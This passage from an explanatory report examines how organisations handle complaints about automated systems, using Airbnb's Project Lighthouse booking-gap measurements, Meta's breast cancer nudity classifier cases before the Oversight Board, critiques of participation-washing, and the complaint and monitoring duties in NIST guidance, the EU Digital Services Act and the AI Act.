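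Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, which Shah and colleagues take as evidence that the process works. The numbers are small, since these percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The first three revisions, which changed the instructions and structure, scored about the same as the original on the test cases, with medians of 83% to 84%. The median rose to about 95% only when the company moved to newer AI models. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that better models contributed more to this rise than their changes to the instructions. The fix for confused speakers is therefore better evidence for the process than the overall trend is.

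A log for bias would also need to record how serious each problem is, because the six categories only record what the company did about it. The company's example of a longer investigation is a suspected mix-up of two patients' data, which needs a faster response than a request for a new button. The log would also need the date of each decision, the reply to the reporter and, with consent, the group affected. Without a record of the group, an analyst could not notice if the software mixes up speakers more often when they have a certain accent.

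"Working as designed" is the most common outcome in the table and the riskiest for bias. It is a fair answer to a doctor who misunderstood a button, but a biased system may also be working as designed, so someone other than the designer should have to approve that answer.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Black guests had complained for years that hosts on the rental site Airbnb turned them away because of their race. In 2016 Airbnb commissioned a civil rights audit, and in 2020 it launched Project Lighthouse with the racial justice organisation Color Of Change to measure the problem. The bias came largely from hosts' decisions, but the site's design determined how much effect those decisions had.

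Measuring discrimination requires data on race, so the project had to overcome the legal worry that all 12 of Deng's practitioners described. Airbnb used guests' perceived race, meaning the race other people would take them to be, and anonymised the data before analysing it. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which outside reviewers commented on before publication. Anonymising can damage data, and *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (2025) explains how Airbnb checks that enough detail remains to detect a gap.

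Airbnb measured how often a booking went through after a US guest clicked "Reserve". In a sample of 750,000 requests from 2021, the rate was 91.4% for guests perceived to be Black and 94.1% for those perceived to be white. By 2023 the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%, according to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024). The gap looks different when one counts the bookings that failed:

| | 2021 | 2023 |
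|---|---|---|
| Failed bookings, Black guests | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Failed bookings, white guests | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Black guests' rate ÷ white guests' rate | 1.46 | 1.37 |

The gap nearly halved in percentage points, mainly because failures became rarer for everyone. Black guests were still 37% more likely than white guests to have a booking fail, compared with 46% two years earlier.

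In 2018 Airbnb tried the most obvious remedy, hiding a guest's photograph from hosts until they had accepted the booking, but this closed only about a fifth of the gap. Airbnb found that guests with reviews succeeded in booking more often, and that Black and Latino guests had fewer reviews. It therefore made it easier for people travelling with the person who booked to receive reviews. It also let more guests, an expected five million or more, use Instant Book, which confirms a stay without asking the host. It made pending requests more prominent to hosts, so that fewer went unanswered, and asked hosts for more specific reasons when they declined.

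Airbnb credits several factors for the improvement, but without a control group, there is no way to tell how much each change contributed. The rate also leaves out people who never clicked "Reserve" because they expected a refusal. Individual complaints continue. *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent* (Michelle, 2026) reports on a Black woman who is suing the company and a property owner, alleging that she was refused a rental because of her race. One allegation can't show whether the gap has changed since 2023, but Airbnb can find out by repeating its measurement.

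### One appeal about breast cancer

In October 2020 a classifier trained to find nudity removed a woman's health post from Instagram in Brazil. The post contained eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of them with visible nipples, which Meta's rules allowed for breast cancer awareness. The user appealed to Meta and then to the Oversight Board, which took the case. Meta then restored the post, but the awareness campaign had already ended. Meta argued that the Board should drop the case because nothing remained in dispute.

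In *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the Oversight Board refused to drop the case after Meta restored the post. Restoring it helped one user, but the classifier could make the same mistake again. The Board found that enforcement errors disproportionately affect women because Meta's rules restrict female nipples but not male ones. In January 2021 it recommended better detection, human review of appeals and regular audits of automated removals.

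The Board thought the cause was the software's failure to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Meta denied this in its *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It said that some people add such words to forbidden pictures to evade detection, so the software can't allow every picture that contains them. Genuine posts about breast cancer were also rare compared with forbidden nudity, which left the classifier few examples to learn from. Meta agreed to improve the detection anyway, and the new version went live in July 2021.

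According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, the change helped send human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed, in the 30 days from 25 February 2023. For a partly overlapping period, from 21 March to 18 April, Meta reported 1,000 such posts. These figures don't include how many posts the reviewers allowed or how many legitimate posts the software still removed, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

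Mistakes continued. In 2023 Meta removed a Spanish user's video about breast self-examination, nine years after she had posted it. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* (2024), she told the Board that nothing would have happened if the breasts had been male. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers 15 more posts by users in 11 countries, all from October and November 2024. Meta restored them only after the Board intervened. Meta had declined to guarantee human review of appeals and, in the Board's view, never addressed the recommendation for regular audits.

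### Participation without influence

Critics argue that consulting people can make a system look legitimate without giving them any power over it. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this "participation-washing". It notes that people already contribute to AI on a huge scale, for example by labelling data, often without recognition. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) warns that participation can exploit communities as well as benefit them. One of its better examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that collected recordings of the Māori language and kept control of the data.

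Some people in industry share the worry. One of the practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed said a company risks "ethics-washing" if it collects reports from the most marginalised users and then doesn't fix the problems they found.

The usual reply is that even limited input prevents harm. The Brazilian user had no say over Meta's nudity rule, but her appeal led to a change that kept thousands of posts from being automatically removed. If she had refused to take part until Meta shared power, those posts would have remained at risk.

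But her case also supports the critics. Meta changed how it enforced the rule but still treated male and female nipples differently, which the Spanish user was still complaining about years later. Limited input works best when people object to something the company agrees is an error. It does much less for people who object to a system's purpose, like the welfare recipients in Amsterdam. Taking part can even hurt them, because the organisation can cite the consultation to defend a decision they opposed.

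An outsider can look for evidence of influence:

| Question | Suggests influence | Suggests a show |
|---|---|---|
| When did people have their say? | While the organisation could still drop the project | After it had settled everything but the details |
| What happened to each finding? | A public record gives a change or a reason for refusing | A report thanks participants and lists themes |
| Who checks the result? | Outsiders, or a published measurement that the organisation repeats | Nobody outside, and the measure changes each time |
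| Can participants object in public? | They can publish their findings or withdraw | They signed an open-ended promise of secrecy |

An organisation can take a proposal seriously and still reject it, so a single refusal is weak evidence that it ignores participants. If participants have never changed anything the organisation wanted to keep, that is stronger evidence.

By these standards, both companies do fairly well on disclosure. Meta responds publicly to the Board's recommendations, so outsiders can see which ones it declined. Airbnb has published the same measure twice, and the results included an embarrassing gap. However, both companies produced their own figures.

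### What the rules require

In the United States, the best-known guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It calls for organisations to give users and affected communities ways to report problems and appeal outcomes, and to use that feedback when evaluating a system. It also recommends collecting feedback from people outside the development team and planning how to override or retire a system. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework.

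The EU's Digital Services Act is binding and has applied to online platforms generally since 17 February 2024, though small companies are exempt from some duties. When a platform removes a post, restricts its visibility or suspends an account, it must give the user at least six months to complain free of charge. It must answer the complaint with reasons and without undue delay, and can't decide it by automation alone. These duties are close to what the Oversight Board asked of Meta. Six of the 11 countries in the Board's 2025 decision are in the EU, though the decision doesn't establish how Meta handled those users' first appeals.

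This duty concerns individual complaints, so a platform can comply and still miss a pattern across them. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. Complaints are an obvious source of evidence of these risks.

The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools. Their providers will have to monitor performance throughout a system's life and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Employers and others who use these systems to make decisions about people will have to tell those people that they are doing so. New York's hiring-tool law showed that few people can complain if they aren't told. But the Act doesn't require every provider to ask affected people about their experience, and a company could try to meet the monitoring duty with data from its business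 customers.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

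The Act also lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach. That right isn't limited to high-risk systems, so people can already use it to report a practice the Act bans. A complaint that a hiring tool breaks the high-risk rules must wait until those rules apply. In the meantime, a rejected applicant can use ordinary discrimination law, which Robin Pocornie used against her university.
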